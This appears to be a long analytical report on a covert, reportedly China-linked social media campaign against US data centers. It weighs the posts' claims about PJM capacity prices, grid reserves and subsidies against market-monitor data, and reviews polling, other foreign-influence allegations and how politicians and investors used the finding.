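The posts claimed that data centers raise household electricity bills and strain the power grid, and that households subsidize the companies behind them. In the region served by PJM, whose auction several posts discussed, the evidence supports the first two claims and partly supports the third. But the posts were one-sided, and their claims fit some parts of the United States much better than others.

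### How a capacity auction works

PJM has to make sure there will be enough power on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of a future year. It forecasts the highest demand, adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, and invites suppliers to offer capacity, a promise to be available when needed. Most offers come from power plants, and some from customers who agree to cut their use. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted supplier the same price, roughly that of the most expensive offer it accepts.

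A small increase in demand can therefore be very expensive. Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts, and suppliers offer 60 at $30 per megawatt-day, 40 at $50 and another 20 at $300. The price is $50, and the region pays $5,000 a day. If a new data center adds 10 megawatts of demand, the region needs some of the $300 supply, and every supplier gets $300. The 10% increase in demand raises the total to $33,000 a day.

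The companies that sell electricity to households pay for their customers' share of peak demand and usually recover the cost through bills. They buy the electricity itself separately.

In December 2025, PJM held the auction that the posts discussed, which covered the year from June 2027 to May 2028. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025), the price was $333.44 per megawatt-day, the maximum allowed under a temporary cap that PJM had agreed on with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM estimated that without the cap the price would have been $529.80 in most of the region. Even at the maximum price, PJM fell 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability target.

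The table shows PJM's main regional price for each year since 2017/2018. Some areas paid more in some years. The last column gives the yearly cost for a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, roughly what a large air conditioner uses.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve above forecast peak demand | Yearly cost of 3 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/2018 | $120.00 | 19.7% | $131 |
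| 2018/2019 | $164.77 | 19.8% | $180 |
| 2019/2020 | $100.00 | 22.4% | $110 |
| 2020/2021 | $76.53 | 23.3% | $84 |
| 2021/2022 | $140.00 | 21.5% | $153 |
| 2022/2023 | $50.00 | 19.9% | $55 |
| 2023/2024 | $34.13 | 20.3% | $37 |
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | 20.4% | $32 |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | 18.5% | $296 |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | 18.9% | $360 |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | 14.8% | $365 |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | 14.7% | $356 |

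The last row comes from PJM (2026), which announced that result in July, after the accounts Linvill found had stopped posting. Starting with 2025/2026, PJM changed how it rates power plants' reliability, so the earlier reserve figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

### What the price means for a household

Three kilowatts is 0.003 megawatts, so the household's cost for 2027/2028 is 0.003 × $333.44 × 365, or about $365. At the 2024/2025 price it would have been about $32, but that year was unusually cheap. The average for the eight years up to 2024/2025 is about $98, and by that fairer comparison the cost has nearly quadrupled.

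This calculation is a simplification. PJM multiplies forecast peak demand by 0.926 to convert it into the units used in the auction, which would lower the $365 to about $338. The 3 kilowatts are the household's use when the whole grid is at its peak, so the figure could be much lower for a family that is away on the hottest afternoons. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, and PJM notes that customers supplied this way are not exposed to the auction price. State regulators also influence how and when a utility can pass on its costs.

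The sum also covers only one part of the bill. Households pay for the electricity itself, long-distance transmission, local wires and taxes as well. After the price rose by 22% in the 2026/2027 auction, PJM expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5% to 5%, Energy Central reported.

The posts also came too early for the capacity price in the news to have affected bills. That price would not reach bills until June 2027, and in January 2026 households were still paying for capacity at the 2025/2026 price of $269.92. The new price was also only 1.3% higher than the previous year's, and the big jump had come two auctions earlier.

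### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated what the auctions would have cost without data centers. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) attributes $6.5 billion of the 2027/2028 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. The monitor called their growth "the primary reason" for high prices. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for data centers that did not exist yet but that PJM expected by 2027/2028. The monitor released these findings on 5 January 2026, the same month the accounts were posting.

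Data centers pay capacity charges too, so other customers do not bear the whole $6.5 billion. The forecast behind the auction included 17,071 megawatts of data center demand. At the auction price, that much capacity costs about $2.1 billion a year. If all those data centers open, other customers will pay about $4.4 billion more than they would have without the data centers, a little under a third of what these customers pay for capacity. For the household in the example, the increase is about $110 of the $365.

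Actual costs in 2026 suggest a similar amount. The July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the wholesale cost of power at $114.50 per megawatt-hour for the first half of the year and attributes $11.11 of it to data centers' effect on capacity prices. At that rate, a household that uses a fairly typical 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $111. Neither figure includes any effect of data centers on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission costs, so the full effect may be larger.

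The claim about household bills is therefore supported in PJM's region. An extra $9 or so a month is noticeable, but much less than the total increase families have seen.

### What else raised bills

Most of the recent rise in PJM's wholesale costs came from the electricity itself. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the total cost rose by about $38 per megawatt-hour, of which energy accounted for $23 and capacity for $13. Energy was especially expensive in January 2026, at more than $155 per megawatt-hour. For 2025, Monitoring Analytics attributed 58.5% of the rise in energy prices to fuel and related costs. Data centers can push up energy prices by making PJM run more expensive plants, but they are not the only reason gas costs more.

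Monitoring Analytics stated that data centers did not account for all of the increase in capacity prices. The auction's total cost rose by $14.2 billion from 2024/2025 to 2027/2028, and the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers is less than half of that. The share would probably have been larger without the price cap, which limited how much the extra demand could add. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, lists the retirement of old plants and the small number of new ones as causes alongside growing demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, adds that investors are reluctant to build because they don't know how many data centers will arrive or how PJM will change its rules.

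Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put much of the blame on PJM itself in *Full of Cold Air*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on data centers and energy. They argue that bills in the region rose by about 20% mainly because of the design of the auction and the way PJM models supply and demand. After rebuilding PJM's planning model, they estimated that errors in it had cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

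Both explanations could be largely right. In the example with the $300 supplier, the region could have avoided the price jump if the data center had not arrived, or if the grid operator had overestimated its needs by 10 megawatts and then corrected the mistake. Either change alone would save the full $28,000 a day, so adding the two savings would count the same money twice. For the same reason, a $12 billion estimate for modeling errors does not refute the monitor's estimate for data centers.

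### Where data centers can lower rates

A large new customer can also reduce what others pay, because much of a utility's cost is for wires and equipment that it has to maintain however much power it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $10 million a year and sells 100,000 megawatt-hours, so its fixed cost is $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data center doubles the utility's sales and requires new equipment costing $4 million a year, the fixed cost falls to $70 per megawatt-hour. If the new equipment costs $15 million a year, the fixed cost rises to $125.

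Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that average retail electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, had tended to fall in the states where electricity use had grown most since 2019. Most of that period came before PJM's capacity prices jumped, and the states where use grew fastest may have had spare capacity or cheap power to begin with. The finding shows that growth does not have to raise bills, but it is weak evidence about a region that is already short of power plants.

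The effect of data centers therefore varies by place. Texas has no capacity auction, so the sum for the household in PJM's region would not apply there. Even within that region, an auction that raises bills in one state may have little effect on a customer in the next state whose utility owns its power plants. National figures don't show these differences. Engadget cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that US electricity prices had risen by 6.9% in the year to February 2026, but that includes increases from every cause. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that wholesale prices rose by up to 267% over five years in areas near data centers. That figure is for the most extreme case and does not measure household bills.

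Some regulators have written special tariffs, or rates and conditions, to keep other customers from paying data centers' costs. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved one that requires large new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for new lines to a data center that never opens or uses little power. The tariff does not stop the data center's demand from raising the price in PJM's auction, which covers the whole region.

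### Whether data centers strain the grid

The 2027/2028 auction is good evidence for the second claim. PJM aimed for a reserve of 20% above forecast peak demand and obtained 14.8%. Forecast peak demand had risen by 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025) attributes 5,100 of these to data centers. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 774 megawatts.

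A shortfall of this kind raises the risk of blackouts but does not make them certain. PJM aims for a reserve large enough that it would expect to run short of power on only one day in ten years. With a smaller reserve, it would expect to run short more often. PJM wrote that it would have to operate with "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk", but would not necessarily fail to meet demand. According to the monitor, the system was reliable in 2025.

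The size of the shortfall also depends on a forecast. Developers often announce data centers they never build, or approach several utilities about the same project. The monitor described the uncertainty in the forecasts as "unique and unprecedented". Charles River Associates noted that PJM lowered its forecast for 2027/2028 after the auction, which reduced the expected shortage.

PJM's next auction, in July 2026, came up 6,831 megawatts short for 2028/2029. PJM then proposed buying additional capacity to fill the gap, a purchase known as a backstop. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

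The auction results support the claim that data centers strain the grid, if "strain" means that they leave PJM with too little in reserve. The results would not support a claim that data centers had already caused blackouts, but neither X nor OpenAI reported that the posts made this claim.

### Whether households subsidize data centers

The third claim is harder to judge because "subsidize" can mean several things. Its most literal meaning is that a government gives a company money or a tax break. Many states exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment, so the complaint about public subsidies in one of the comic strips has some basis. But those tax breaks do not appear on an electricity bill, and whether they cost residents money overall depends on what taxes the data center pays and whether it would have been built there without them.

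The word can also mean that other customers pay costs that a data center causes. Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitor, thinks this is happening in PJM's region. His company has called the effect a "massive wealth transfer" and written that other customers should not be "a free source of insurance for data centers". It wants data centers to bring their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer affects other customers' prices.

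One can reasonably object to calling this a subsidy. In the example with three groups of suppliers, the data center pays the same $300 per megawatt-day as everybody else. Other customers pay $25,000 a day more than before, but that money goes to the owners of power plants. A growing suburb or a new car factory would raise the price in the same way, and people do not usually call that a subsidy. The cartoons of data center operators carrying off the public's cash therefore show the money going to the wrong people, at least in the auction.

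The objection is weaker for data centers that do not exist yet. When PJM buys capacity for a data center that opens late or never opens, the data center is not there to pay its share, and other customers pay for supply they did not need. Those customers bear a risk that would otherwise fall on the developer, which is much closer to a subsidy. Nearly all of the cost that the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/2028 auction was for future ones.

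Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies accepted part of the criticism in March 2026, when they pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that they could not keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, because the ordinary auction combines their demand with everyone else's. A company that offered to pay all its own costs could therefore still raise the price for a household in Maryland.

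The dispute has continued since X's announcement. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that in November the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its next auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. Advocates from Maryland and four other states then took the request to FERC. PJM wants to hold the auction on 9 December and argues that the price cap already protects customers and that a delay would be disruptive, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

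The subsidy claim is partly supported. Households in PJM's region bear costs and risks that data centers create, but the auction does not transfer households' money to the data centers' owners.

### True claims from a disguised speaker

On their main points, the posts agreed with PJM's market monitor. Several consumer advocates in Maryland have made the same argument about household bills under their own names, and X called the debate legitimate.

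The posts misled readers mainly about who was speaking. If a post says that the auction price was $333.44 and links to a news story, readers can check the number, and it doesn't matter who wrote the post. But if an account posing as an Ohio mother writes that her bill went up by $40, readers have only her word for it. The mother does not exist, so the statement is false even if thousands of real Ohio families could truthfully say the same. Several such accounts also give a false impression of how many local people are angry.

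The disguise also hid the motive behind the posts. People reasonably read an argument differently when they know someone paid for it. Most readers expect a utility's advertisement about the benefits of data centers to leave out the drawbacks, even if it is accurate. The accounts gave readers no such warning. The operators asked for comments that blamed data centers and did not, as far as OpenAI described, ask for any mention of fuel costs, plant retirements or PJM's own rules. Real campaigners are often just as selective, and nobody has shown that the posts were worse in this respect. But readers who knew that a contractor in China had written the posts would have had more reason to look for what they left out.

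## Whether the accounts influenced opposition, and how the finding was used

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and the accounts were posting in the middle of that period. Their posts had almost no audience, so they cannot have contributed much to the opposition by themselves, but the accounts might have belonged to a larger Chinese effort that did. X's announcement also affected the debate by giving politicians and investors a new argument against the opponents.

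### The polls

Pollsters have asked about data centers in different ways. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, reports in *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* on a survey that asked registered voters about a new data center near where they live. It has used the same wording four times, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Change Research, a polling firm, began asking voters about data centers in their local area in March 2025, according to its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

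The University of Pennsylvania's figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Public First's poll for Politico asked about data centers within 3 miles of people's homes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). YouGov asked whether building new data centers was good or bad for the country. The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) gives the dates and answer options for one of YouGov's surveys, and RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* gives the percentages.

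| When people were asked | Pollster | Question | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | Local area | 51% | 26% |
| August 2025 | Heatmap | Near where they live | 43% | 42% |
| 5–10 December 2025 | Change Research | Local area | 36% | 52% |
| January 2026 | Public First | Within 3 miles of home | 37% | 28% |
| February 2026 | Heatmap | Near where they live | Not reported separately | 51% |
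| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | In their area | 21% | 49% |
| 2–18 March 2026 | Gallup | AI data center in their area | 27% | 71% |
| 3–7 April 2026 | Change Research | Local area | 25–26% | 65% |
| 15–28 May 2026 | Heatmap | Near where they live | 21% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | Good or bad for the country | 22% good | 48% bad |
| 16 June–19 July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | In their area | 14% | 61% |
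| July 2026 | Public First | Within 3 miles of home | 24% | 41% |
| 8–13 August 2026 | Heatmap | Near where they live | Not reported separately | About 75% |
| Released 25 August 2026 | YouGov | Good or bad for the country | 24% good | 47% bad |

Every pollster who repeated a question about local construction found more opposition the second time. The levels vary widely between polls, and much of the difference comes from the answers people could choose. In March, Gallup found 71% opposed, while the Pennsylvania researchers found 49%. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly in favor to strongly opposed, with no neutral option. The Pennsylvania survey let people choose neither, and about 30% did not take a side. If those people had been forced to choose and had split the way the others did, opposition would have been 70%, almost the same as in Gallup's poll.

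One survey by the communications firm Milltown Partners found slightly more support than opposition, 38% to 34%, for a data center near people's homes, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). A difference between one pollster's early figure and another's later one is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

Axios and The Next Web dated the second Pennsylvania survey to early August, but the interviews ended on 19 July. News reports also dated Gallup's survey to May, two months after the interviews. Gallup had never asked the question before, so its 71% figure cannot show whether opinion had changed since January.

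YouGov's figures hardly changed over the summer. People can think a data center is bad for their town without changing their view of what it does for the country. The Pennsylvania researchers likewise found that views of AI in general did not change while local opposition rose 12 points.

Data centers remained unpopular through the midterm elections. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on 23 November, said opposition to them had a "huge impact" on the results. Its 57% is lower than Heatmap's August figure, but comparing polls from two different pollsters can't show that opposition had begun to fall.

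### Why the rise does not show that the posts worked

Change Research's surveys are the most useful for judging the posts' influence, because two of them came before January. Local opposition doubled from 26% in March 2025 to 52% in December, and reached 65% by April 2026. Two-thirds of the rise happened before the posts that Linvill found. Opposition rose by an average of about 3 points a month both before and after the December survey. Ipsos, another pollster, found 47% opposed at the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*.

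The operators' main message was also already familiar. In the December survey, 88% of voters were at least somewhat concerned about the effect of data centers' electricity use on energy prices. In late January, while the accounts were posting or had just stopped, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of adults thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% thought mostly good. A quarter had heard nothing about data centers, so there were still people to persuade. Kennedy (2026) reported in September that Pew had found views more negative than in January.

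Heatmap's figures show opposition growing faster after the posts. It rose by 9 points from August to February and by 20 points from February to May. But people mostly read a social media post within a few days, and X had probably suspended the accounts by then. An effect that began months later would need some explanation, such as real people copying and sharing the cartoons, which nobody has reported finding.

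In the same months, utility bills rose, companies proposed large new sites, and newspapers covered PJM's auction. By 9 March, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to pause construction, according to NationofChange. Any of these could have changed far more minds than the posts. The operators probably chose the subject because so many Americans were already angry about it, so the opposition likely influenced the posts more than the reverse.

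The size of the audience is a stronger argument than the timing. A generous estimate gives Linvill's 90 posts 3,000 views. If the accounts he did not find did equally well, all 200 accounts would have had about 10,000 views. The 12-point rise in the Pennsylvania surveys represents about 29 million of the country's roughly 240 million adult citizens. Even if every view had come from a different American who turned against data centers because of the post, the accounts would explain about one in 3,000 of the changes in opinion.

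A poll could not detect an effect that small. The second Pennsylvania survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points, which corresponds to more than 8 million people. Measuring the posts' influence would require comparing people who saw them with similar people who did not, and only X's records could identify who saw them. A cruder test is whether opposition was limited to the places the posts discussed, and it was not. Gallup found 63% opposed in the West, which is entirely outside PJM's region.

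The posts may have persuaded a few people, but the polls provide no evidence that they did, and the posts' audience was far too small to explain the national change.

### Other covert accounts

A wider Chinese campaign could have influenced opposition to the data centers even though these 200 accounts could not. People who believe such a campaign existed cite other covert accounts, stories in Chinese state media and funding for American activists. The evidence for each has to be judged separately because, for example, an article in a state newspaper is not covert, and a European foundation's donation to a climate group has nothing to do with a bot farm.

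The best evidence of further covert activity comes from Graphika. In June, it identified 119 inauthentic accounts on ten platforms and linked them to Spamouflage, according to News Radio 94.3 WSC's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026), which cites Politico. The accounts posted AI-generated messages and images about data centers, AI and competition between the United States and China. Graphika's finding makes it harder to argue that Data Center Bandwagon was one contractor's isolated experiment.

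But this still involved only about 12 accounts per platform, and Graphika does not think foreign accounts lead the debate. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED in *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that the company had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two exceptions. One was a network with AI-generated avatars that commented on many social issues and "sporadically" mentioned American technology companies. This may be the same 119-account network. The other was a group of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that posted AI-generated images against data centers and might exist only to make money.

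Industry groups had made a broader accusation in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. They blamed China, its proxies and countries in its "sphere of influence" for a wave of posts, but admitted they could not say precisely how many. Their examples came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, with none from China. Some of the posts repeated or exaggerated American news stories. One Facebook page run from Bangladesh, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers, far more than any of the accounts Linvill found.

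That page shows that a foreign account can reach a real audience on this subject, but not that China was behind it. Someone in Bangladesh who earns money from clicks would post about whatever angers people in Indiana, and in 2026 that was data centers. So the foreign accounts with the largest known audiences may have been the least politically motivated.

Linvill acknowledged that he can't rule out secret payments to influencers. He told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public republished, that China would hardly need to pay anyone, because the people talking about data centers were "real people with real passions". He also thought China's government cared more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their neighbors. The second argument has some force, but Spamouflage accounts posed as Texans in 2022 to oppose a rare earths plant, so Chinese operators sometimes get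 involved in local American disputes.

Another of Linvill's arguments is less convincing. Andy Masley's essay *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, published three weeks before X's announcement, reports Linvill's view that a government serious about covert influence would probably not have used OpenAI's own product. But OpenAI has caught a user linked to Chinese law enforcement using ChatGPT for that purpose, so an operator's use of ChatGPT, even if careless, does not rule out a government client.

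The Washington Free Beacon argued that if China was using X, it was probably also using TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook. This is likely, but additional accounts increase influence only if people see their posts.

### State media and The New York Times's reporting

On 9 July, The New York Times reported that China, Russia and others were trying to inflame the debate over data centers. The newspaper relied mainly on research by Alethea, a Washington company that sells intelligence about online threats. Alethea had found about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, according to Masley. That is about four a day across the three countries, a small fraction of their coverage of AI.

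Russia supplied most of the covert material. A Russia-linked group, Storm-1516, published two invented stories about data centers in Armenia. The Chinese examples were mostly articles that state media published openly, and Masley judged that much of this was boasting for readers in China. Alethea's findings are therefore useful evidence that several governments have noticed the subject, but they add little about covert Chinese accounts.

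In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Grayson Richards (2026) found that nearly all of Alethea's examples translated, reposted or adapted the work of American journalists and researchers. For instance, Chinese outlets had repeated reporting by Reuters and The New York Times about household utility bills, and accounts that appeared to be pro-Russian had shared thermal images of data centers first broadcast by PBS, the American public television network. Alethea did not dispute this, but replied that foreign actors often invent nothing, "likely because they have realized they do not need to".

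Accurate material can still be propaganda. A Chinese newspaper that reports every American protest against data centers, and no protests against Chinese ones, gives its readers a distorted picture even if every sentence is true. But Americans could read the same stories in American newspapers, which have far more American readers. To show that the Chinese coverage influenced opposition, someone would have to find Americans who had learned about data centers from it.

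Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that "to suggest so would be dishonest." The Times also wrote that the impact "remains to be seen", as ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) points out. Still, Alethea called data centers the first industry in which the foreign influence "playbook" had "fully played out", and warned of stalled permits and radicalized opposition. A reader could easily take this to mean that foreign propaganda was already stopping projects.

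### The allegations about funding

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for cryptocurrency, made the most widely cited case for a coordinated campaign. Its first report, on 18 May, combined Chinese state media, European donors and a network of American left-wing groups. Supporters took it as proof of an organized effort. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* (2026) argued that actors aligned with the Chinese Communist Party were "coordinating efforts behind the scenes".

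Masley traced the report's largest figure, more than $2 billion, to grants from foundations and donors based mostly in Europe, not to Chinese money. The grants supported hundreds of American groups working on climate, health and other causes, mostly over ten years or more, and some of those groups later opposed data centers. The institute linked one donor, the Oak Foundation in Geneva, to China partly because it had given $1 million to make China's overseas infrastructure projects less polluting. The foundation made that grant in 2018, years before the American dispute over data centers began.

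In December 2025, more than 230 organizations signed a letter asking Congress to halt new data centers. Masley checked the signatories and found two with loose ties to the left-wing network funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. Even if both had acted on Chinese instructions, which nobody has shown, the letter would have had almost as many signatures without them.

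The Singham network is the most serious part of the institute's case. It moved about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, and a 2023 Times investigation found that groups in the network had produced material closely aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Masley accepts that the network is aligned with the party and has tried to influence Americans' views of data centers, but he disputes the effect attributed to it. Its articles specifically about data centers appeared in mid-2025 or later, after local opponents had already blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion.

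In a second report in June, the institute looked at 21 local campaigns in 14 states that involved the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party whose leaders overlap with those of Singham's nonprofits. In Prince George's County, Maryland, party members trained residents to canvass and ran a petition that gathered 20,000 signatures, and the county executive paused permits for data centers. The Maryland campaign is much better evidence of an effect than anything known about the X accounts.

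It is weak evidence that China had an effect. The party's members organized in public, and the residents who signed the petition were real. The institute did not establish that Singham funds the party, which was founded in 2004, well before he built his network. Elsewhere the party's role was often minor. In DeForest, Wisconsin, for example, a residents' group led the campaign and the party "provided support". The institute itself described American opposition as "real and mostly homegrown".

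Several groups named in the first report denied having any Chinese funding or involvement. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor who wants to build a very large data center in Utah, had called local opponents "proxies for the Chinese government". He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit; Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy; and several individuals. "We are certainly not a Chinese cell," said Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies. O'Leary's claim that the nonprofit had received millions from China is hard to reconcile with its revenue, which was about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

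On 25 June, O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China had funded them. Fox News, which had broadcast some of his claims, issued a correction, and most of those he had named sued him for defamation. His retraction does not clear every other accused group, but it shows how widely such an accusation could spread before anyone checked it.

### How politicians and investors used the finding

Politicians were blaming China before X or OpenAI had published any findings. On 5 May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) called China an "all-purpose bogeyman" in arguments over slowing AI down. Later that month, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told Fox Business that the debate was "bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda".

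In early June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the director of the FBI and two White House technology advisers. They claimed that evidence "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" and asked for a briefing by 18 June. They relied mainly on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and on another group's report about European donors. They also cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That figure measures the effect of all opposition and does not show how much of it, if any, was due to China.

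On 10 June, the day OpenAI published its report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party". He accepted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs. But he mentioned the $2 billion soon after describing Singham's network, so a reader could easily mistake the European donations for Chinese ones. He also noted that prosecutors had not charged any group in the network under the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register.

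On 3 September, a week after X's announcement, the conservative Heritage Foundation published *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary by Owen (2026). Owen still described the House Republicans' efforts as "queries" into potential foreign sources, but concluded that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party had "aggressively amplified" opposition.

Unlike the earlier reports, X's statement let these politicians cite a large number of accounts that the platform itself had found. X had claimed only that the posts "could" manipulate the debate, but Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman from Florida, responded that China and other adversaries were running several psychological operations on American platforms, "and it has been working". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, quoted him and added "true".

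Some investors went further. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that "the negative sentiment started with China". The accounts X described could not have started it, because most of the local opposition in Change Research's surveys came before them. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, said more generally that China, Iran and others were trying to divide Americans. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute accused China of magnifying anger in an otherwise organic opposition movement.

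DiResta complained that politicians were describing 200 accounts in a bigger network as 200,000 accounts "manufacturing opposition to American data centers". The mistake was easy to make because X's announcement contained both numbers. DiResta compared the reaction to how some on the left blamed "Russian bots" after the 2016 election. In both cases, foreign accounts existed, and people used those accounts to avoid asking why real Americans disagreed with them.

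The accusation also came up in Alabama's campaign for governor. Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate, had told a business conference in August that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from China". His Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, was proposing a one-year halt to data centers. Alabama Daily News (2026) reported Tuberville's remark alongside X's finding and wrote that Chinese bot farms "are fueling Americans' distrust" of data centers, a stronger claim than X made.

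Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, complicated the claim that China was behind the opposition. He had frozen data center construction in August. On Fox News the day after X's announcement, he agreed that China was trying to influence the debate but said, "I haven't done it because of anything said by China," The Next Web reported. He said he had listened to constituents, and that the power demand he was looking at was five times what the state could currently supply.

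The Texas governor's denial is weak evidence by itself, because a governor would be unlikely to admit that Chinese propaganda had changed his mind, and he might not know if it had reached his constituents first. The power shortage he described is a better reason to believe him, because it would have been a problem for Texas with or without Chinese posts. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, had also paused some permits in July. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that if those two governors agreed on something, it was "probably not a Chinese psyop".

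### The companies' stake in data centers

Woolley objected that the research on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from large technology companies that want to build them. This is true of X and OpenAI, but Graphika and Alethea, which have also published on the subject, are not large technology companies, though both sell services to organizations worried about online threats.

Musk has a direct interest because he wants to build a SpaceX data center, Colossus 3, in Cochise County, Arizona. In November, the state's attorney general asked officials to postpone any decisions. Her chief concern was the project's demand for power, Heatmap reported. The posts X reported in August had made the same complaint about other data centers. OpenAI also has money at stake. In January, the month of the posts, it announced a $500 million investment in the energy company SB Energy and a lease on a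 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, according to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026).

The companies profit from data centers, which is a reason to check their findings but doesn't make the findings wrong. Only OpenAI had the prompts, and only X had the login records. Where outsiders could check, the accounts looked fake.

OpenAI reported that it had found no meaningful breakout, and Nimmo told journalists that the debate "existed already". Both statements weaken the case against real opponents, so OpenAI's interest in discrediting them cannot explain the statements. X called the debate legitimate, which also counts in its favor, but it left out the audience figures. A figure close to zero would have made the announcement much less useful to people who want more data centers. X may have had another reason for the omission, but it has not given one.

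Critics of the China theory have interests too. Activists want the public to see them as independent, and a politician who has just restricted data centers wants credit for listening to voters. Masley is harder to dismiss on these grounds because he thinks much of the opposition is misguided, and a Chinese plot would have been a convenient explanation for it.

A company's interest may affect which cases it publishes more than what it writes about them. If a platform removed five foreign networks that attacked data centers and five that praised them, but announced only the first five, every announcement could be accurate and readers would still think that all the foreign propaganda opposed data centers. Neither X nor OpenAI has said whether it found any fake accounts that supported data centers.
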